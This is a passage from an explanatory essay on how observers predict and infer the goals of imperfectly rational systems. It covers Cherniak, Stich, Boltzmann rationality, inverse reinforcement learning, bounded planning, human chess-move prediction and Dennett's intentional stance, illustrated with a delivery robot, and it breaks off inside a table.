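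Economists sometimes defend the assumption of perfect rationality as a harmless simplification, like the perfectly elastic particles in the theory of ideal gases. Cherniak thinks it is often more like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once wrongly believed was released when things burned. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, examines Cherniak's argument by separating simplifications that affect only quantities, and can be reversed, from those that can't be reversed. An observer can correct for the robot that ignores small risks by changing one number and keeping the rest of the calculation, but no such adjustment would turn a model of a perfect mathematician into a model of a human one.

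### Checking 138 propositions

Cherniak shows that removing every contradiction quickly becomes unmanageable, even though it sounds like a modest demand. A truth table tests whether a set of beliefs is consistent. It has a row for every combination of true and false, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. Suppose the robot believes that there is building work, that if there is building work, the corridor is blocked, and that the corridor is not blocked.

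| Is there building work? | Is the corridor blocked? | "There is building work" | "If there is building work, it is blocked" | "It is not blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | False |
| Yes | No | True | False | True |
| No | Yes | False | True | False |
| No | No | False | True | True |

No row has "True" in all three of the last columns, so the beliefs are inconsistent. A table for two basic propositions needs only four rows, but each further proposition doubles the number of rows.

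In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. He takes a proton to be 10⁻¹³ cm across, so the computer checks about 3 × 10²³ rows a second. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it could check about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows. A table for 138 independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, and would take the computer about 37 billion years to check.

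Cherniak's conclusion is therefore correct. The article misprints the time for each row as 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds, about nine times too long, but the next line of his calculation uses roughly the right speed. Physicists now put the age of the universe at about 13.8 billion years, which lowers the largest table the computer could finish from 137 propositions to 136. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more propositions.

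Modern programs can often check much larger sets of beliefs than truth tables can, by ruling out many rows at once, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Faster hardware will not make a machine with many beliefs perfectly consistent, so an observer should not assume that the machine has noticed every conflict among them.

### Which inferences to expect

"Some, but not necessarily all" doesn't specify which inferences, and Dennett complained that any lower standard gives an observer no reason to draw the line in one place rather than another. Cherniak answers that she can use psychology to draw it. People have a rough idea of which inferences are hard, and expect others to make the easy ones. They also know that someone has to bring two beliefs to mind together before he can combine them. A man who is thinking both "I am playing the trumpet" and "if I play the trumpet, the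 landlord will be angry" will almost certainly expect the landlord to be angry. If he hasn't thought about the landlord all day, he may keep playing without expecting this.

Cherniak uses this second point to explain why people's beliefs conflict. A person recalls different beliefs in different kinds of situation, so two contradictory beliefs may never come up together. The robot whose route planner and screen use different information is an extreme case.

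This is a good answer to Dennett, but minimal rationality predicts little without a theory of which inferences are easy for the system. Cherniak accepts this. Long experience has given us such a theory for people, but our ideas about what is easy for a machine may be badly wrong. The delivery robot can compare ten thousand routes before a person has compared two. But if nobody has programmed it to connect a row of desks with the workmen who left them, it won't infer, as any visitor could, that the desks will be gone when the workmen have finished.

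### Attributing beliefs by likeness

Stich wants to do without an ideal of rationality altogether. He develops W. V. Quine's suggestion that when we report what someone believes, we imagine ourselves in his state of mind and say what would then be natural for us. On Stich's account, to say that a man believes the shop is shut is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would make us sincerely say "the shop is shut". An important requirement is that the two states lead to similar inferences. Because we compare other people with ourselves, and we know that we make mistakes, we can attribute beliefs to them without assuming that they are ideally rational.

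Stich uses this to explain why the lemonade boy is easy to understand and Otto is not. Most of us have got a sum wrong, but we can't imagine seeing the light, remembering the instruction and not thinking of the evacuation. The account is close to Grandy's principle of humanity.

Working through the problem oneself can also improve predictions. A customer who does the subtraction in her head and notices where she nearly slips has some idea of where the boy giving her change might go wrong. The rules of arithmetic would give her only the right answer. She does have to remember what subtraction was like at his age, because an accountant who relied on her present abilities would overestimate the boy.

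*Replies to Critics*, a later work by Stich, returns to Mrs T, a woman with a disease that gradually destroyed her memory. President McKinley's assassination in 1901 had deeply shocked her. Near the end of her life she could still say that he had been assassinated, but she could not say whether assassinated people die or what death is. Stich argues that we would no longer say she believed McKinley was assassinated, because her words had lost their connection with the other beliefs we hold alongside that one. Anyone who credited her with the belief would wrongly expect her to know that he was dead.

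How much likeness we need depends on what we want to know. In an example of Dennett's that Stich discusses, Jacques shoots a Frenchman in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him on the spot, and Tom and Boris read about it in the papers. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder there, though their states of mind differ greatly. We can treat them alike if we want to predict how they would answer a question about where the murder happened, but not if we want to know who will be worried about the trial.

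Stich came to doubt his evidence for this account. In *Replies to Critics*, he admits that he relied on his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students, and that other people's intuitions often differ from philosophers'. This weakens his claim about how people ordinarily attribute beliefs. It has less bearing on whether attribution by likeness predicts well, which an experimenter could test by comparing the predictions with what people do.

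The method becomes less reliable as the system becomes less like the observer. Dennett imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both act as a woman called Mary does. Ruth's internal processes closely copy Mary's, while Sally reaches the same results by a different computation. Dennett allowed that Sally's delays and errors might not match Mary's. Someone who knew Mary's weaknesses could use them to predict Ruth's mistakes, but would have no reason to expect the same mistakes from Sally.

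Stich accepts that his account does not cover minds very unlike ours, and calls this its "Protagorean parochialism", after Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things. He doubts that Dennett's appeal to what a system ought to believe does any better with such minds. He asks whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, or only that there is food there, or that something tasty will follow if it flicks its tongue, and he thinks we hardly know what the question means. Such questions are often easier to answer for a machine with a narrow task and a manual, as the receptionist found with the delivery robot.

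The manual helps her much less in predicting the robot's mistakes. If the robot has 300 parcels to deliver, she may expect it to forget one, as she would. It forgets none, but it makes two trips to the same office because one label reads "Room 214" and another "Rm 214". She would never make that mistake, and will probably expect it only after seeing it happen.

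## Predicting systems that err: noise, bias and limited planning

A receptionist who has seen a delivery robot occasionally take the slower corridor can allow for such mistakes without knowing their cause, by predicting that it will probably take the better route. Noisy rationality is a model of choice in which better actions are more probable but not certain. Under Cherniak's minimal rationality, an agent attempts some of the actions that make sense for it. Noisy rationality also gives each action a probability.

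In the usual version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*b* × its expected utility), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The number *b* measures how reliably the robot chooses the better action. Here *p* is again the robot's degree of belief that the short corridor is blocked, and *c* is the number of minutes it would spend to avoid people. With the two corridors as its only options, the formula becomes

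P(long corridor) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(7*p* + *c* − 3)))

The short corridor is worse than the long one by 7*p* + *c* − 3 minutes. If *b* is 0, the robot is equally likely to take either corridor. As *b* grows, it behaves more like the rational robot, which takes the long corridor whenever 7*p* + *c* is above 3.

Under this formula, the more time a mistake wastes, the rarer it is. If *b* is 0.5, a robot that would lose 1 minute by taking the short corridor still takes it 38% of the time, but one that would lose 10 minutes takes it less than 1% of the time. Small errors in the receptionist's estimate of *p* have much the same effect, so the randomness need not be inside the robot.

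### How much one trip reveals

Suppose the receptionist knows that *p* is 0.2. She thinks the robot is equally likely to ignore people (*c* = 0) or to be willing to spend 3 minutes avoiding them (*c* = 3). On a busy morning, the robot takes the long corridor. She can then use Bayes's rule to update the probability that *c* is 3, but the result depends on the value of *b* she assumes.

| *b* | Chance of the long corridor if *c* = 0 | Chance of the long corridor if *c* = 3 | Probability that *c* = 3 after one long trip |
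|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 67% | 68% |
| 1 | 17% | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 99.9% | 99.97% |

With *b* at 5, one long trip makes the odds about 3,000 to 1 that the robot avoids people. With *b* at 0.5, the odds are only about 2 to 1, and she would need to see eleven long trips in a row to be as sure. She learns more from each action when she assumes the robot is more rational.

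The receptionist can therefore infer too much from one mistake. If *b* is really 0.5 and the robot ignores people, it will still take the long corridor on 31% of busy mornings. If she assumes that *b* is 5, she will treat the first of these trips almost as proof that it avoids people. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind of error. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward, the counterpart of utility, from its behaviour. The researchers varied *b* for agents in simple grid worlds, from ones that moved at random to ones that acted perfectly. With only a few examples to learn from, their program did best when it assumed that the agent was less reliable than it was. They advise that slightly underestimating rationality is safer than overestimating it.

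A wrong value of *b* also distorts the estimated strength of a desire. Suppose the robot takes the long corridor on 67% of busy mornings over several months. The receptionist will conclude that *c* is 3 if she assumes that *b* is 0.5, but 1.74 if she assumes that *b* is 5. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a mistake about an agent's randomness amounts to rescaling its rewards, because its choices depend only on the product of *b* and the rewards. Doubling *b*, for example, has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling every reward.

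The receptionist can avoid this problem by finding, as before, the length of the long route at which the robot switches routes. At that length, a noisy robot takes each route half the time whatever *b* is, because *b* affects only how sharply the proportion changes as the route gets longer or shorter.

Developers use the same formula when they train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the formula as the standard model of human choice for such training and proposes adjusting *b* to give less weight to comparisons that are likely to reflect a bias.

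### Errors that are not random

Noisy rationality works badly when a system makes the same mistake every time. The robot described earlier has a route planner that treats any chance of a blockage below one half as zero. At night, with *p* at 0.45, the long corridor is slightly better, and with *b* at 0.5 the formula gives a 52% chance that the robot takes it. But the robot takes the short corridor every night. The formula puts the chance of ten short trips in a row at about 1 in 1,500. Raising *b* makes the prediction worse, because a higher *b* describes a more reliable robot, which would take the long corridor more often.

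If a few more blocked trips raise *p* to 0.55, the formula's output rises only from 52% to 60%, but the faulty robot switches to the long corridor and takes it every time. An observer who knows about the fault will predict both the habit and the switch, while one who treats the error as noise will be unsure on every trip and may wrongly explain the short trips as a preference for the short corridor.

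Learning also produces errors that a fixed amount of noise cannot describe. A new robot may try the slower corridor often in its first week and hardly ever in its tenth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality models an agent's inability to get the most reward, not its learning or exploration. An observer could imitate exploration by letting *b* rise over time, but she would need to know roughly how fast the robot learns.

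Even when an error is random, it helps to know where it occurs. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one noise setting for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out. A delivery robot with a worn wheel may choose corridors perfectly and still wander from side to side. If the receptionist blamed the wandering on its choice of route, she would trust its next choice too little.

### False beliefs and temptation

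An observer who knows what kind of mistake a system makes can include it in her model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and for time inconsistency, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them. Their motivating example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who treats departures from rationality as noise will conclude that this person simply likes smoking, and she may predict the next cigarette well while still being wrong about what the smoker values.

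They represented time inconsistency by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly afterwards. In a simple version, an agent divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *d*. It prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to it now. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to it now. On day 30, its preference reverses and it takes the $100.

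Such an agent's behavior depends on whether it can foresee its own change of mind. Evans and colleagues imagine Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice's walk is hard to explain without a change of mind, because if she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to another branch of the same shop closer to where she started.

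Their program compares many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, and uses Bayes's rule to infer which of them probably took the observed path. In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise, which made its predictions of future choices vague.

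Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. This only weakly supports their view that people agreed with their program. Their stated margin of 7 percentage points already includes an even split, and the usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14. The agents were drawings, so nobody could check which answer was right.

False beliefs add more possible explanations. In one version of Beth's walk, her longer route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. When participants had no information about what the agent knew, many gave the second explanation. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what Beth will do once she learns that the shop is closed. She would then have a reason to take the longer route only if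 she were avoiding doughnuts.

An observer who understands a person's bias can even learn preferences that perfectly rational behavior would not reveal. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one he prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals his preference.

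### Plans that stop too soon

Some systems make mistakes because they cannot plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent with this limitation. The agent looks ahead until it reaches a randomly varying limit on the number of possible situations it can examine, then follows the most promising partial plan it has found. It plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. In a noisy-rationality model, by contrast, the agent knows the best route but sometimes fails to take it.

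One test uses a maze with locked doors, keys and three coloured gems. Each key opens only one door. In one example, an agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. An observer who assumes perfect planning would rule out the blue gem, because a perfect planner who wanted it would not waste the key. If the observer instead allows for short plans, they can see that opening the door was a short-sighted step towards the blue gem.

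The researchers' program keeps a large set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives less weight to guesses that don't fit and extends the plans of those that do. The researchers compared it with a noisy-rationality program and with eight people's judgements on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The limited-planning program's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-rationality program. On one path the agent turned back to fetch a second key, and people quickly changed their minds about its goal. The noisy-rationality program did not quickly revise its estimate of the goal, because it assumes that agents sometimes move at random, and such an agent may well undo its last few steps.

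Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each program ranked the true goal first. The table gives the results three-quarters of the way along the paths.

| Task and number of possible goals | Limited planning | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality, with the paths supplied in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% |
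| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the gem and server tasks, the ordinary noisy-rationality program did no better than chance. It has to work out the best action in every situation for every possible goal, and these tasks have too many situations for it to finish. When the researchers supplied the observed paths in advance, so that it could focus on the relevant situations, it beat the limited-planning program on all four tasks at this stage. It did so even though the inefficient paths had been generated by the same model that the limited-planning program uses. These results are better evidence that limited planning takes little computation than that it correctly explains people's mistakes. The limited-planning program did fairly well on paths from five human volunteers, scoring 79% in the gem task and 73% in the word task.

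Later work has added other kinds of mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) includes agents that confuse their goal with a similar one, as well as agents that plan badly or do something they didn't intend. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents models that estimate each agent's goals together with the limit on how much computation it can use. These models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant and predicting human chess moves. The estimated limits also correlated with players' skill.

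### A rational robot and its opposite

All these methods start with an assumption about the mistakes a system makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer can't learn both a system's goals and its mistakes from its behaviour, even if she knows everything it would ever do and prefers simple explanations.

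Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns those scores into actions. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent's behaviour if they produce exactly that behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, at least one compatible planner exists, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless.

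In the delivery robot example, suppose that *p* is 0.2 and *c* is 3, so that on a busy morning the totals are 6.4 minutes for the short corridor and 5 for the long one. One observer believes that the robot wants to save time and avoid people and that it chooses rationally, so she expects it to take the long corridor, which has the lower total. Another believes that it wants to waste time and meet people, but always chooses the worst action for its goals. He thinks the short corridor would serve those goals better, so he also expects it to take the long one. The two observers will make the same prediction for every other trip too, as Datteri's rules for the most and the least rational action already suggested.

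Adding noise doesn't help. The formula for the long corridor contains the product *b*(7*p* + *c* − 3). Reversing the signs of both factors leaves the product unchanged, so a robot that usually chooses well can behave exactly like one with the opposite goals that usually chooses badly.

The two observers' accounts are almost equally simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A programmer only has to put a minus sign in front of the planner and the reward function to turn the first account into the second. Most people would still reject the second account as needlessly complicated.

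Some empty accounts are among the simplest of all:

- The robot wants nothing, and its planner is a complete list of what it does.
- The robot wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and always does what it wants.
- The robot hates doing exactly what it does at each moment, and always does what it hates most.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the robot's behaviour, which any compatible account must contain in some form. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being would be longer, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. Their results about simplicity apply only to "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, because someone could invent a language in which the correct account was a single symbol.

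### What the theorem means for prediction

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the agent perfectly. Their theorem is about recovering the agent's goals, so it doesn't show that anyone will predict the robot badly. The two receptionists with opposite theories predict where the robot will go equally well. The empty accounts are useless to a predictor because she could write one down only if she already had the full list of the robot's choices, which is what she is trying to predict.

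The difference between the two theories matters when someone changes the robot or tries to help it. Suppose an engineer replaces its planner with a perfect one without changing its desires. The robot will still avoid crowds if the first observer was right, but will seek them out if the second was. A manager who wanted to help the robot would clear the corridor on the first theory and fill it with people on the second.

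Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observers cannot learn these from behaviour, but people must share many of them, because they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Some of these assumptions are easy to defend for an artefact. A company that sold robots designed to choose the worst action for their purpose would soon go out of business, unless it had also given them the opposite purpose. In practice, the receptionist can rule out that exception because she knows what her employer paid for.

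The observer can also look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls. She may want his money and be judging by the cards, which make it unlikely that he can win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence. These goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check its code to see whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. This would help identify its goal only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. For example, a variable called "cost" in the robot's planner is evidence about the robot's goals only if the programmer named it accurately.

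A program can also learn the planner from data, with as few assumptions as possible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that this could give better estimates of an agent's rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was only an approximation, and the researchers lost far more accuracy by giving up exact planning than they gained by learning. They concluded that observers need to combine learning from data with what is already known about human biases.

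### Predicting human chess moves

Chess allows a large-scale test of these ideas, because websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games by players of known strength. A chess engine, a program that looks for the best move, can stand in for an observer who assumes that players want to win and choose perfectly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested how often engines predict the moves that people make, using games from the website Lichess with separate test sets for nine levels of skill. The tests excluded the first ten moves of each game (five by each player) and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

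Versions of Stockfish, then the world champion engine, chose the human's move between 33% and 41% of the time. The best version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. Picking legal moves at random would match far fewer, so assuming that a player wants to win and knows how helps predict their moves, although the engines still missed more than half of them.

The researchers then weakened Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it could search, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had limited their agents' planning. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and for almost all players, including weak ones, one of the strongest versions predicted best. If weak players simply looked less far ahead, the weakened versions should have predicted them better. But the moves an engine makes with a shallow search differ from a human beginner's, even when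 it loses as often.

The researchers' own program, Maia, learned from people's mistakes as well as their good moves. They used Leela's neural network design but trained it to predict the next human move instead of the best one. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players at one level. The versions predicted up to 52.9% of moves correctly, and each did best on players near the level it had learned from. They were also better than Leela at predicting blunders. When the researchers let Maia search ahead, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Searching is essential for finding good moves, but it seems to have made Maia less likely to choose the moves that look natural to people.

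Two later programs improved on this. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate versions with a single program that takes both players' ratings into account. The original versions could predict that players at one level would find the right move, slightly better players would miss it, and players better still would find it again. Their predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with skill in only 1% of a sample of positions, compared with 27% for Maia-2. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3. *Matilda* (2026), a later paper on modelling players, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. The table gives results on two test sets, so only figures in the same column are directly comparable.

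| Program | Tang and colleagues' test (rapid games) | Monroe and colleagues' test (blitz games) |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, best version | 40.4% | |
| Leela, best version | 44.5% | |
| Maia | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Allie, a program that reads the whole game as a sequence of moves | | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | | 57.1% |

Part of the improvement came from using the game's earlier positions. Tang and colleagues had left these out, because in theory a chess player needs only the current position and they believed the history had little effect. Monroe and colleagues found that including the last seven positions improved their predictions substantially. Human players carry plans from move to move, so their recent moves are evidence of what they are trying to do.

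An accuracy of 57.1% may be closer to the limit than it looks, because different people play different moves in the same position and a program that names a single move can't match them all. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure for ignoring the natural variability of human choice. If 60% of players castle in some position and 40% push a pawn, a program that gives those probabilities scores 60%, and so does one that gives castling a probability of 100%.

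Predictions can also improve when the program is tailored to the individual player. According to *Matilda*, retraining Maia on one person's games raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but this took at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000 the original Maia was often better. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from players with similar habits and needs only about 20 games. Similarly, an observer can start predicting a new delivery robot's mistakes from those made by other robots of the same model.

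Maia can predict a player's mistakes without a separate description of her goals and biases. But like a chess rating, it relies on past games, so it cannot take a new goal into account. If a coach promises a beginner a prize for keeping her queen, someone who knows about the prize can expect her to refuse a queen exchange she would usually accept.

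## Testing whether the intentional stance beats a simpler description

A program such as Maia can predict well without attributing goals, so an observer who does attribute them needs a way to check that they improve her predictions. Fitting the behaviour isn't enough, because she can describe anything as rational if she may choose any beliefs and desires she likes. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show this mathematically for systems that turn inputs into outputs, with or without some randomness. Every such system has at least one interpretation in terms of states that combine features of belief and desire, although the interpretation may be trivial.

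### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett himself raises the problem in *True Believers*, using the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But Dennett already knew that it wouldn't move, and he chose the belief and desire to fit. He disqualifies the lectern as a believer because the intentional stance adds no predictive power.

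This condition excludes fewer cases than one might expect. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. He could therefore protect a water pump, he said, by making a better path more obvious. A householder who knows no physics can use this description to make a prediction she couldn't have made before.

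Someone who thinks a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer will correctly expect it to turn on the boiler, but an engineer can make the same prediction from the wiring. Dennett doesn't want the thermostat's status as a believer to depend on which of them is watching. He points out instead how little content its "beliefs" have. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so only its present connections make its states about heat. He then imagines giving it a way to see shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until in practice only one interpretation is left. The additions also give an observer more to predict. For example, she might expect the thermostat to order fuel before a cold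 spell even if it had never done so.

In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the AI researcher John McCarthy compares calling a thermostat intentional to counting 1 and 2 as numbers. He thinks a theory that left out such simple cases to satisfy sceptics would be harder to build. He adds that people often know things about a thermostat that they can express best in intentional terms, even though a repairman would use the design and physical stances. For example, a tenant who sees a lamp just below the thermostat can predict a cold evening, because the thermostat will "believe" the room is warm. However, she could also predict this from the fact that the boiler stays off while the sensor is warm.

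### Bennett's unity condition

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposes a stricter condition. An observer may use intentional concepts only if they unify episodes that no simpler description unifies. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so an observer gains nothing by adding that the animal wants food.

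Other animals seek food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. These situations and movements may have nothing in common except that the situations give the animal a way to get food and the movements get it. An observer can then predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow" without knowing which movements it will make.

Bennett allows for mistakes. The animal's situation only has to resemble, in what the animal can sense, one in which it could get food, and its movement only has to be one that would probably have gotten it food in such a situation. A delivery robot that drives into a corridor full of desks can still pass this test if it had detected no difference between that morning and others when the corridor was clear.

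The thermostat fails this test because one sentence about when it closes a switch describes everything it does. The delivery robot would fail too if it always used one corridor for some rooms and the other corridor for the rest. But if it also changes its route because of building work, a slow door or a delivery deadline, its trips may have little in common except that each followed the route it had reason to expect would be best.

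The same condition helps an observer choose which desire to attribute. Suppose a monkey's warning cry sends its companions up a tree. The monkey may want them to think a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb. Bennett would look for situations in which the companions could use the information in other ways. If the monkey also cries out in those situations, all its cries have in common is that they get the others to do whatever a leopard's presence requires.

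### Patterns and compression

Applying Bennett's condition requires a way to tell which of two descriptions is simpler. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares their lengths. He shows six frames of 900 dots, all made by a program that prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to produce five black bars. The program gets 1% of the dots wrong in the clearest frame, 10% in another, 25% in two more, 33% in the fifth and 50% in the last, where no bars are visible.

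Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A sender could instead state the rule and list the exceptions. The clearest frame has about nine exceptions, and 10 bits are enough to identify any dot, so the list takes about 90 bits. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

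Numbering the exceptions stops saving space at about 10% noise, when there are about 90 of them and the list takes the full 900 bits. The most efficient code would need about 420 bits at 10% noise, 730 at 25% and 820 at 33%, and would save nothing at 50%. But a receiver who can accept being wrong about a quarter of the dots doesn't need the exceptions, so the very short description "bars with 25% noise" is good enough. Similarly, an observer who attributes beliefs and desires accepts some wrong predictions in return for a description she can use.

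The intentional stance sometimes saves an enormous amount of work. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian physicist. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear her ask someone who is bringing the boss home to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human immediately predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same answer, but has to calculate many things, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision.

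Beliefs and desires chosen only to fit the behavior also fail to shorten its description. Dennett considers a sender who transmits a whole frame by naming it "F". The name is short, but a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long. Similarly, explaining each of the robot's trips by a new desire takes at least as long as listing the trips. For the lectern, "it never moves" is shorter than any account of what it wants.

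Two descriptions can also tie for best. Dennett allows in *True Believers* that this may happen with two rival sets of attitudes, and that the presence of one pattern doesn't rule out the other. Suppose one receptionist's account of the robot is wrong about 10 of its last 100 trips. A second receptionist's account adds that the robot dislikes a noisy door, and is wrong about only 5. Identifying each exception takes 7 bits, so the second account saves 35 bits by having five fewer. If stating the dislike takes 35 bits, the two accounts are equally good, yet they may give different predictions the next time the robot has to pass the door.

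A predictor's purpose also differs slightly from a sender's. The Bactra Review's review of Dennett's *Brainchildren* notes that he discusses patterns in a single record. Someone who wants to reproduce a system's typical behaviour, rather than one particular record, can describe randomness very briefly, since coin tosses can be imitated by tossing a coin. The receptionist needs to know only how often to expect exceptions, not which past trips were exceptions.

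### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace length with probability. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by its goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. They think the two descriptions of a thermostat are about equally simple.

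A purely reactive system can still be easier to describe as an agent. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

The test has three steps:

1. Take a set of possible devices and find the average probability, *D*, that they would produce the observed behaviour.
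2. Do the same for a set of possible goals to get *G*. The test assumes that an agent usually takes an action that is best for its goal and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first.
3. Give "agent" and "device" equal probability at the start. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then *G* / (*G* + *D*).

Suppose the delivery robot makes two trips to each of four rooms, and the receptionist knows which corridor is faster for each room. Her only candidate goal is fast delivery. Her candidate devices react to the room number, with a separate habit for each room that she has to learn from scratch. If every possible rate is equally likely at first, the probability of a particular sequence of *n* choices, *k* of them of one kind, is

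1 / ((*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *k*))

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*. If all eight trips use the faster corridor, *G* is 1/9. For the device, two matching trips to one room have a probability of 1/3, so *D* is (1/3)⁴, or 1/81. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 90%. One goal covers all four rooms, while the device needs four separate habits, which is Bennett's unity condition in numerical form.

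| Eight trips | *G* | *D* | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by the faster corridor | 1/9 | 1/81 | 90% |
| One by the slower corridor | 1/72 | 1/162 | 69% |
| Two by the slower corridor, to different rooms | 1/252 | 1/324 | 56% |
| Two by the slower corridor, to the same room | 1/252 | 1/81 | 24% |

In the last row, the robot may have an unchanged goal of fast delivery but a wrong distance for one room in its map. The test still classifies it as a device because the test assumes that agents' errors are random, and this robot makes the same error every time.

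The result also depends on the list of goals. If the receptionist had started with ten equally likely goals, and each of the other nine fitted only half the trips, eight perfect trips would give a probability of about 50% instead of 90%. If she had left out fast delivery, the robot could have looked like a device no matter how well it pursued that goal.

Orseau and colleagues applied the test to paths through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate devices reacted to what was in front of them and their own last move, while the candidate agents each had the goal of reaching one balloon. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability under each description. Lower scores are better, and a score 7 points lower means odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of that description.

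| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
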